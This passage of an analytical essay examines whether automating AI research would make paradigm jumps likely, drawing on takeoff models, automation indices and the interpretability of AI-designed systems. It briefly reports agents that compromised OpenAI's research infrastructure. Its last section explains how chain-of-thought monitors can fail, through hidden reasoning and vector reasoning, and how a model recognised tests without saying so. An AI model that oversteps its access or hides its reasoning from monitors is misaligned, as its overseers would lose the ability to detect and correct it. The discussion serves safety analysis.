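The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A rises, so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, even on a fixed stock of chips. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

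Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

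### Optimizers and paradigms in one equation

Chan and colleagues list new paradigms among software advances, along with more efficient training, better synthetic data and better research management. A new paradigm therefore raises A in the same way as the others.

A takeoff model that represents algorithmic progress with a single efficiency variable, A, does not distinguish refinements of the current paradigm from new paradigms. A new optimizer that halves the compute needed for training doubles A, and so does a way of learning without gradients that halves the compute. Ten refinements that each double A have the same effect as a single discovery that multiplies it by 1,024.

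This is reasonable for some purposes. A company that wants to know how many automated researchers its chips can run doesn't need to know where the efficiency came from. But in the equation, further research gets harder by the same proportion after every doubling. A new paradigm might instead open up many easy improvements that nobody has had a reason to look for. It could also make much of the automated researchers' knowledge useless, which would reduce E just as A went up. And the gain in A, like a compute-equivalent gain, may have no finite value.

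### Davidson's models and the limits of software

Tom Davidson of Forethought has built several of the best-known takeoff models. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group with its own model, describes his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. Effective compute is A multiplied by the compute used in training. As AI systems take over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises A and therefore effective compute. In this model, a better way of learning is thus equivalent to more training compute.

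The model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than he assumed, and newer data move the median prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A later model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden focuses on the period after full automation, when software might improve very quickly on existing hardware. They have to assume how far current software is from the limit of what software can do, and the role of new paradigms depends on how that limit is defined. If it is the best possible gradient-trained network, the model covers only refinements. If it is the best possible software of any kind, Davidson and Houlden are assuming that researchers will find every paradigm needed to reach it.

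Figures from Chan and colleagues show how much the limit set on A can matter. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, A grows a thousandfold in about 17.5 months and a millionfold in about 18.7. Suppose the current paradigm allows only the first thousandfold gain. Someone who sets the limit at a millionfold is then assuming that automated researchers can discover a new paradigm, get it working and refine it by another factor of a thousand in about five weeks. Without any limit, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues warn that such equations break down at the extreme, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

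Davidson and three co-authors have since modelled software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team found that automating both fast enough could in principle bring explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Discovering paradigms could be one of those tasks, but nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they would slow the rest.

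### Research taste in the AI Futures model

AI Futures built its own model around research taste instead of efficiency alone. In the first stage, AI systems learn to do all of a leading company's coding. In the second, their research taste comes to match the best human researcher's, which completes the automation of AI research. In the third, they improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

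The forecasters expect further gains in coding to matter less and less, because the company will run short of compute for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so they ask whether improvements in taste alone could keep progress accelerating, which they call a "taste-only singularity". The answer depends on how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a typical researcher's, how quickly AI taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In their median case, taste alone is not enough, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of their simulations, though, the doublings get faster.

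Research taste comes closer to what a paradigm jump requires, because somebody has to judge that an approach is worth pursuing while its results are still poor. But the model gives an AI system a single level of taste. A researcher can be very good at guessing which change to a transformer will help without knowing which alternative to the transformer deserves five years of work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested already showed uneven judgement, forming reasonable first hypotheses but abandoning the ambitious ones too soon.

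Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has offered his own judgement about paradigm shifts, separate from the model's output. He thinks the most plausible weaknesses of current systems are that they can't keep learning on the job and that they need too much data. He doubts that either has to be fixed before AI can automate most AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts of this sort to begin soon after automation speeds up research. He also wonders whether forecasters should represent new paradigms as an annual probability that the trend in AI abilities changes slope, which would at least give them their own variable.

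### The 15% threshold

The calculations about r above start from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI research could already be speeding itself up while people still do part of it. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining, in their sense, if AI capabilities keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

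(return to research) × (extra research effort from capability) × (extra capability from efficiency) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing from a 1% change in another. The return to research is again λ/β, or r, but Cunningham and colleagues count both compute and labour as research effort. They set this return at 1 because A and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.

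They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying A by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, so the third quantity is roughly 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average should be further below the threshold. But the gain per point was probably rising over this period, so it may have been above the average by the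 end.

Whether the 9% estimate falls short of the threshold also depends on the return to research. The threshold is 15% if that return is 1, but it would fall to about 13% at a return of 1.2 and about 8% at 1.9, the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. At 1.9, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold. This is only a rough check, because the two papers measure research effort differently.

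None of the three quantities shows what kind of research improves. AI systems that score one point higher on the index might be much better at tuning a training run but no better at finding a new way to train. Cunningham and colleagues partly address this problem by dividing A into components.

### Growth spurts

Suppose training depends on two processes with efficiencies A1 and A2, and AI helps to improve only the second. If both processes are necessary and their compute costs add up, then

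1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. The table keeps A1 at 2 and lets A2 grow.

| A2 | A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0% |

Even unlimited progress on half of the work only doubles overall efficiency, and the first tenfold improvement in that half brings most of the gain. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel produced limited savings for the same reason.

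Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stall because the part that AI improves no longer matters much. Progress resumes if AI also begins to improve the other part. A spurt can also end because there is little room for improvement. If a company's code already uses half of its chips' capacity, better code can at most double the speed, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands.

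In these models, AI helps most where checking a result takes little time or compute. An agent can measure within minutes whether a finished model runs faster, but judging a new architecture requires training runs, and a new paradigm would be even harder to check.

An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, fits this expectation. It compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the agents' results come from a single run and the human labour costs come from interviews with contributors.

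The formula shows when a paradigm jump would be most valuable, although it doesn't describe the jump directly, because A1 and A2 are parts of one way of training and a new paradigm could replace both. Suppose AI has pushed A2 to 200, but A is still only 1.98. A method that made the first process unnecessary would remove the term 1/A1 and raise A to 200. That is too optimistic, since the new method would need resources of its own, but the better the refinements have become, the more a laboratory gains by removing the part they can't improve.

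Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think it plausible that AI systems will make rapid progress on measurable research problems but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as a model that learns efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. They also allow that work on measurable problems could lead to such a breakthrough, since an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating its weights while in use.

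### Paradigm shifts as a separate pathway

Genewein and colleagues describe several pathways instead of modeling takeoff with a single equation. Paradigm shifts are one of four pathways they list from AGI to artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI more capable than large organizations of people. The others are scaling, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive self-improvement. All four could happen at once.

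They expect true paradigm shifts to come mostly when researchers reach the limits of the current paradigm. They consider it nearly impossible to predict what a shift would bring, so they don't estimate how often shifts would happen or how large they would be. Instead, they recommend theoretical work on superintelligence that would hold under any paradigm. Leaving out an estimate is more honest than giving an unsupported one, but it leaves forecasters with little to calculate.

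The two pathways also overlap. Genewein and colleagues include AI systems that design new architectures and optimizers in recursive self-improvement, so a paradigm shift found by automated research would belong to both. They acknowledge this overlap when discussing bottlenecks, where they suggest that AI below human level could help find a replacement for large neural networks if these networks turn out to be insufficient.

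They also discuss how research tends to get harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could start 18 times as many automated researchers within hours or weeks. They conclude that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle.

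That is convincing if the missing ingredient is labour, but less so if it is a concept. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner that systems trained on human abstractions may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. If this "abstraction barrier" is real, increasing E would bring more refinements but hardly any new paradigms, and a single value of r could not describe both.

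### Whether past discoveries are already in r

Estimates of r are based on the history of AI, so they include the effects of any large discoveries in that history. For language models, the data used by Ho and colleagues cover the arrival of the transformer, a depth 3 change, but no depth 4 change, because neural networks trained by gradient descent were in use throughout. The historical record therefore provides some evidence about large discoveries within the current paradigm, but almost none about leaving it.

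Even the depth 3 discoveries are a problem if they account for much of the total efficiency gain. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction for large training runs, the move to the transformer accounts for about 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

If r is 1.5 with the transformer's gain included, removing that gain while keeping all the research effort would lower r to about 0.4, far below the level at which progress accelerates. This calculation overstates the drop, because some of the effort went into finding better architectures and should be removed too. The transformer's gain also depended on growing compute, which is one reason Chan and colleagues think historical estimates of r may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Still, a forecaster who uses the historical r assumes that automated researchers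 will make discoveries like the transformer about as often, for the same effort, as people did.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons r might be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. The usual calculation also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. That objection seems strongest for paradigm jumps. If jumps depend on unusual ability, an AI system with that ability could make them happen much sooner than its effect on ordinary research would suggest.

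Suppose that automation speeds up only refinements. Suppose also that A currently triples each year, that refinements and deeper discoveries contribute equally to this growth on a logarithmic scale, and that refinements within the current paradigm can still multiply A by 100. At the present pace, those refinements would take a little over eight years. If AI made refinement ten times as fast, they would take ten months, and A would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. After that, only deeper discoveries would increase A, by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which is slower than before automation began.

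These numbers are invented. Each deep discovery would presumably open up new refinements, which AI systems would exhaust in months, and people freed from routine work might look for deep discoveries full time. But a forecaster who saw only the first ten months could easily mistake them for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Adding jumps to a model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes room for a jump explicitly. He gives each paradigm a frontier, X, which is the highest capability it can reach. Research gets harder as current capability, x, approaches X. Whether improvements amplify from one generation of AI to the next depends on

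R = g · (X − x) / h

g is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, and h sets how sharply research gets harder near the frontier. The effects of small improvements grow over successive generations if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

If X = 1, x = 0.8, g = 6 and h = 2, then R = 0.6. The paradigm is nearly exhausted, and self-improvement is dying out. If a breakthrough moves X to 2, R rises immediately to 3.6, and improvements amplify again until x approaches the new frontier. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could come in separate bursts, one for each paradigm. He chose his parameters for illustration, and nobody has measured X for the current paradigm.

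He also adds the breakthrough by hand. Nothing in his equations determines when it comes or whether automated research makes it more likely. A model that could answer this would need a rate of discovery for jumps, kept apart from the rate for refinements. A simple version is

P = 1 − exp(−p · m^θ · T)

P is the chance of at least one jump within T years, p is the yearly rate of jumps at the present level of effort, m is how many times effort on unfamiliar approaches has grown, and θ is how much that extra effort helps. If p is 5%, m is 10 and T is 5, then P is 92% when θ is 1, 39% when θ is 0.3, and 22% when θ is 0, meaning the extra effort doesn't help.

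The model would also need assumptions about what happens after the discovery. A new approach might start out worse than the transformer and have its own value of r. The automated researchers' skills might only partly carry over to it. Laboratories would probably move effort towards new approaches as refinements ran out, so m would depend on progress within the current paradigm.

The hardest parameter to estimate is θ. Researchers can measure the returns to ordinary AI research because it produces thousands of results, but only a handful of events in the history of AI might count as paradigm jumps, all made by people. Cunningham and colleagues want records of which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI-assisted research. If companies sorted those records by depth of change, forecasters could at least see whether automation was producing more depth 3 discoveries or only more tuning.

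## How much automation would make a paradigm jump likely

The chance of a paradigm jump depends more on which parts of AI research are automated than on how much of it is. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Five levels are enough to consider the likelihood of a jump: writing code, running experiments, choosing experiments, choosing questions, and allocating compute between research programmes.

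### From writing code to allocating compute

Automated coding helps every kind of research, but it may help unusual research most. Someone improving a transformer can start from well-tested libraries, while someone with a new learning method has to write nearly everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff now use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, such as exploratory tools. The same passage describes over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Companies may use much of their automated coding this way, to repair the systems they already have.

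Automating experiments mostly favours refinement, because agents do this work best when someone has already decided how to score the results. In one Anthropic study, the problem was to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. Teams of agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. But agents could also help improve a new learning method. If a laboratory asked them to, they might do in weeks some of the tuning that the transformer has had over nine years.

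Better choices of experiment should speed up whatever programme a laboratory is already pursuing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the AI had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The company picked moments when the person could have done better, so these figures don't show that AI has better judgement than people. With 129 cases, sampling error alone means the second figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 72%. The test also rewards models for staying on track, and although most detours waste time, a new approach often starts as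 a detour from an old one.

Choosing questions matters more for a jump, and automating that choice could help or hurt. By default, agents concentrate on a few topics, though instructions can make their choices more varied. An agent asked for the most valuable question about language models will stay within that subject. To reach depth 4, it would have to be free to ask whether a system could learn without gradients, even if the answer wouldn't help the company's next product.

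How a laboratory allocates compute could outweigh everything else. Suppose it spends 20% of its research compute on new approaches. If agents make refinement far more productive, a manager or an AI system that follows measured returns will move compute towards refinement. If the exploratory share fell to 5% while agents made each unit of exploratory compute twice as productive, the amount of exploratory work would halve. If the share stayed at 20% and each unit became three times as productive, exploratory work would triple. Automating the other four levels could therefore make a jump less likely if the laboratory responded by exploring less.

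### Where present systems stand

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide what to scale up.

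High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output tokens. This is weak evidence about influence, because a decision to abandon a research programme can fit in one sentence, even if the programme's code runs to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement about who sets priorities is more informative.

Anthropic has tried to measure automation across the whole range of research work with an index that uses Epoch AI's scale, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3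 or above, and none was at level 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so an AI system was judging AI's contribution. The rise may also look steeper than the underlying change, because if many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level.

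The index is also poorly suited to detecting a paradigm jump. It lists the work Anthropic does now, so an approach that needed different work might not appear in it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own list has the same weakness, since future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

By these figures, current systems do much of the work of coding and running experiments, and some of the work of choosing them. An expert interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) similarly says that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

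People still control the allocation of compute too, as OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 showed. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On August 7 it added restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers seem to have moved to the closest available substitute. A week is too short to show whether a longer restriction would lead them to a different kind of system.

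### The five-stage road map

Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed another scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* outlines the stages. At first, an AI system carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers. It then starts choosing how to upgrade itself. In later stages, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment. In the last, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers expect the path to be clearer in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, and give no timetable.

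The road map's early stages correspond roughly to writing code, running experiments and choosing between experiments. But the stages measure how autonomous a system is, not how much its research changes the paradigm, so a system at the final stage might still produce only refinements.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an early example of limited self-improvement. Over four rounds, the system tried different training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model and used the results to change its approach to later experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will simply start producing better AI by itself "nonsense", and argues that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. Kayla Blomquist,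 an AI researcher at Oxford, expects a gradual handover in which there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

It is also hard to prove that a system has reached the final stage. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a strict test for robots that would also suit software. The old and new improvement procedures get the same starting system, experience and budget, and the test compares how well the resulting robots perform across many tasks. They reserve their highest level for systems that pass such a test under an independent evaluator, and found none in the work they surveyed.

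### Lindy's Law with automation

Lindy's Law, which Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm, also gives a rough way to put numbers on the effect of automation. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t), or 25% within three years for one the size of the transformer. This assumes that today falls at a random point in the wait between the two advances. If automation multiplies the pace of exploratory work by s, three years of work at the new pace count as 3s years at the old one:

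P = st / (T + st)

| Last comparable advance | Only refinement speeds up (s = 1) | Exploratory work triples (s = 3) | Exploratory work halves (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 36% | 9% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 5% | 13% | 2% |

The transformer was only a depth 3 change. A jump to a system that learned without gradients would be a bigger break than any change in the table since 1967, so the bottom row may be more accurate for such a jump.

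The rule relies on a single interval. If n comparable advances came in the past τ years, counting the one at the start, a version that uses all of them is

P = 1 − (τ / (τ + t))^n

With n = 1, this is Alexander's formula. Counting the three advances in the table since 1967 gives a 14% chance for the next three years. Starting in 2010 and also counting chatbots and chain of thought as full advances gives a 50% chance. The choice of list therefore matters about as much as whether automation triples exploratory work or halves it.

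Hindsight also distorts the list of advances in Astral Codex Ten. Few people in 2017 could have known how important the transformer would be. An equally good idea published in 2025 would not be on any such list yet.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the next three years would contain slightly more effort than the past nine, and the rule would give 53%. Alexander sticks to calendar years because he thinks ideas get harder to find at about the rate that fields add researchers. On that view, automation improves the odds only if it makes effort grow faster than usual. The formula for s also assumes that tripling exploratory work triples the rate of discovery. If it raised the rate only 1.4-fold, the chance would be 32% instead of 50%.

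### Four answers about the threshold

On the most demanding view, a jump needs superhuman research taste. History is evidence against this, since people with ordinary human taste found backpropagation and the transformer. Defenders of the view would have to argue that the remaining ideas are harder to recognize, or that only exceptional judgement could identify a good one without an expensive training run.

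Anthropic considers a future in which the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more compute and data. Getting past that limit might take a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer, and people would have to find it because AI systems would lack the judgement to do so. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. It also argues that AI can speed up progress without that judgement, because "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart" and most work in between is incremental. That is a good argument that AI would speed up refinement, but it doesn't explain where the next paradigm-shifting idea would come from.

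Another answer is that expert-level agents would be enough if there were very many of them. Tom Davidson, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks the number of top researchers behind today's biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". Chan and colleagues estimate that once agents reach expert level at about the present running cost, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If people as good as the inventors of the transformer are rare, having tens of thousands of times as many should make a paradigm jump more likely.

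Besides having similar blind spots, these agents would compete for GPUs. If 1,000 researchers now share 100,000 GPUs for experiments, each has 100. A million agents sharing the same GPUs would have a tenth of one each, even if running the agents took no compute. That could be enough for problems that agents can solve by reasoning or with tiny experiments, but developing a new learning method might take larger ones.

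According to a third group of arguments, people directing fast agents could be enough to make a paradigm jump likely. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that hypotheses and implementation were both crucial, but that hypotheses were quick to form and implementation was slow (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). If so, fast agents could let a person with ten strange ideas test all of them instead of one. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before full automation.

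How much automation would help depends on which parts of research agents can speed up. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose it is 5%, and agents do the other 95% ten times as fast. A project's labour would then take about a seventh of the time, and by the Lindy formula the chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years would rise from 25% to 70%. But *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* warns that a fivefold acceleration of labour doesn't necessarily make research five times as fast. If half of the project's time originally went on training runs, and these got no faster, the project would speed up only 1.75-fold, and the chance would be 37%.

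People might also become worse at having ideas if they stopped doing the experiments themselves. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A researcher who reads only an agent's summary could miss an odd result that would have suggested a new approach.

Alexander's view of laboratories' incentives suggests a fourth answer, that no amount of automation will make a jump much more likely until scaling stops producing gains. If so, automation could affect a jump mainly by changing when those gains end. It might exhaust the easy refinements sooner, or find enough of them to keep language models improving for years.

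This argument explains well why a company might not adopt a new method, but it is weaker at explaining why nobody would discover one. Academics and small companies can use research agents too, and a method that worked well on a few GPUs could succeed without a leading laboratory's approval. Limits on large training runs would also change the incentives. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If a slowdown capped the size of training runs for several years, companies would gain less from scaling and more from finding a more efficient way of learning.

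Of the four, the case for people directing fast agents has the best historical support, since people with gradually improving tools made every earlier advance. It is compatible with Alexander's answer, because people and agents might discover a new paradigm early and the laboratories might leave it unused until they needed it.

### Observations that would tell them apart

| Observation | Answer it would support |
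|---|---|
| Agents with better judgement than the best researchers make deep discoveries that larger numbers of expert-level agents miss, using the same compute | A jump needs superhuman taste |
| Adding expert-level agents, without a better model or more compute for experiments, brings more deep discoveries | Large numbers suffice |
| Deep discoveries become more frequent while people still choose all the questions | People directing fast agents suffice |
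| New approaches win in small tests, but laboratories scale them up only after language models stop improving | No level suffices while scaling pays |

Paradigm jumps are so rare that anyone testing these answers would have to count depth 3 discoveries instead. That count may be misleading if leaving the paradigm takes a different ability from improving it.

CSET judges existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated research, and notes that nearly all data from inside companies comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report, among other things, how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and running AI researchers. To assess the chance of a paradigm jump, it would also help to know how much experimental compute goes to systems that don't learn by gradient descent, and how long a laboratory keeps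 funding such a project when its results are poor. OpenAI's September figures sort agents' work by phase of research and Anthropic's index sorts it by degree of automation, so both sets of figures could keep rising while exploratory work shrank.

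## Whether AI-designed systems would be easier or harder to interpret

Better company records would show what automated researchers were working on, but people would also need to understand the resulting systems. They might understand a system's *design* (its architecture, code and training procedure), its *internal workings* (what the trained weights compute and how that produces the system's behaviour), or its *reasoning as it runs*, which today's language models mostly write out as text.

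Engineers know the design of today's language models and can usually read the models' reasoning, but they know little about the internal workings. An AI-designed successor could be easier to understand in its design but harder to follow in its reasoning. For example, an AI system might cut the training code to two pages but also stop the model from reasoning in words.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

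Automated search usually scores a design on what it does, so it doesn't favour designs that people can understand unless someone adds legibility to the score. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, for example, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary program to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip with rearrangeable logic. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long.

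The program kept a population of 50 candidates, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range that had occurred during evolution, but made errors when it was hotter or colder. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about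 7%, and it took another 100 generations to recover.

Human engineers avoid designs like this because they could not work them out on paper. As Thompson explains, they divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Evolution tests the whole circuit at once and does not need these restrictions.

Engineers later explained much of the circuit. They found that one part began to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and they worked out how the other parts turned this difference into a steady output. But they could not explain how the circuit registered the pulse's length, because everything they could observe was inactive during the pulse. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components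 reproduced the behaviour.

They could still tell that the circuit was very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation, which would matter to a user, because each pulse returned it to the same stable state. People may similarly be able to establish some safety properties of an AI-designed system without fully explaining how it works.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that two other researchers, Bird and Layzell, also had difficulty explaining the oscillators they had evolved. But it adds that evolutionary programs have several times produced designs that other inventors had already patented. So a search that doesn't select for legibility can still produce a familiar design, if that design is good and easy to reach.

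### AI-designed wireless chips

More recently, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used AI to design wireless chips. The engineers specify how the chip should behave, and the program works backwards to a layout. Live Science reports that the program treats the chip as a single object instead of combining established elements. According to Princeton University (2025), the layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* quotes Sengupta as saying that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". It also reports that the method takes minutes where conventional algorithms may take weeks.

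In both cases, people had the complete design. Thompson had all 1,800 bits, and the Princeton engineers have the exact shape of every piece of metal. The engineers can't explain why each piece has its shape, so they don't fully understand how the chip works. But they can use the well-known laws of electromagnetism to calculate how a finished chip will respond to a signal, and then measure the response.

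A wireless chip also has a narrow function that engineers can test across its whole range of frequencies, which makes the missing explanation less serious. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so people would need some understanding of how it works to predict what it will do with the rest.

USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes programs that produce unfamiliar chip designs without a neural network or training data. They find layouts across several layers of metal by guided random search. The designs seem to be unfamiliar because the programs search for performance alone, so AI research could also produce unfamiliar systems, whether the designer was an evolutionary program or a language model.

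### Reasoning outside text

Safety researchers use programs called chain-of-thought monitors to read a model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that these monitors may not work on future systems. Models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and what they write becomes less faithful to it as they get larger and more capable. Transformers can also do hidden calculations while writing meaningless filler tokens. Lermen thinks an automated researcher trying to make models more efficient might give them methods of reasoning that people can't read.

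One such method would let a model reason in vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario intended as a forecast, explain why this could be attractive. In an ordinary transformer, the only information that returns from the last layers to the first is the token the model has just written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most

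log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each could carry up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Researchers at Meta published a version of this idea in 2024.

The method makes training less efficient because each step depends on a vector from the previous step, so the model can't process a whole training text in parallel as a standard transformer does. *AI 2027* suggests that companies had not adopted the method because of this inefficiency, and predicts that research will have reduced it by April 2027. Automated researchers would be well suited to this work, since training speed is easy to measure. But *AI 2027* also allows that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make bad intentions much easier to notice.

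If a model's written reasoning disappeared or became misleading, people could still look for signs of its reasoning inside the network. They could use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular kind of content in a model's internal values. Lermen reports that in tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, probes found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognized it was being tested, while the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Probes can detect things the text leaves out, but they are a poor replacement for text that anyone can read, because they can give false alarms and a researcher has to know what to look for before training one.

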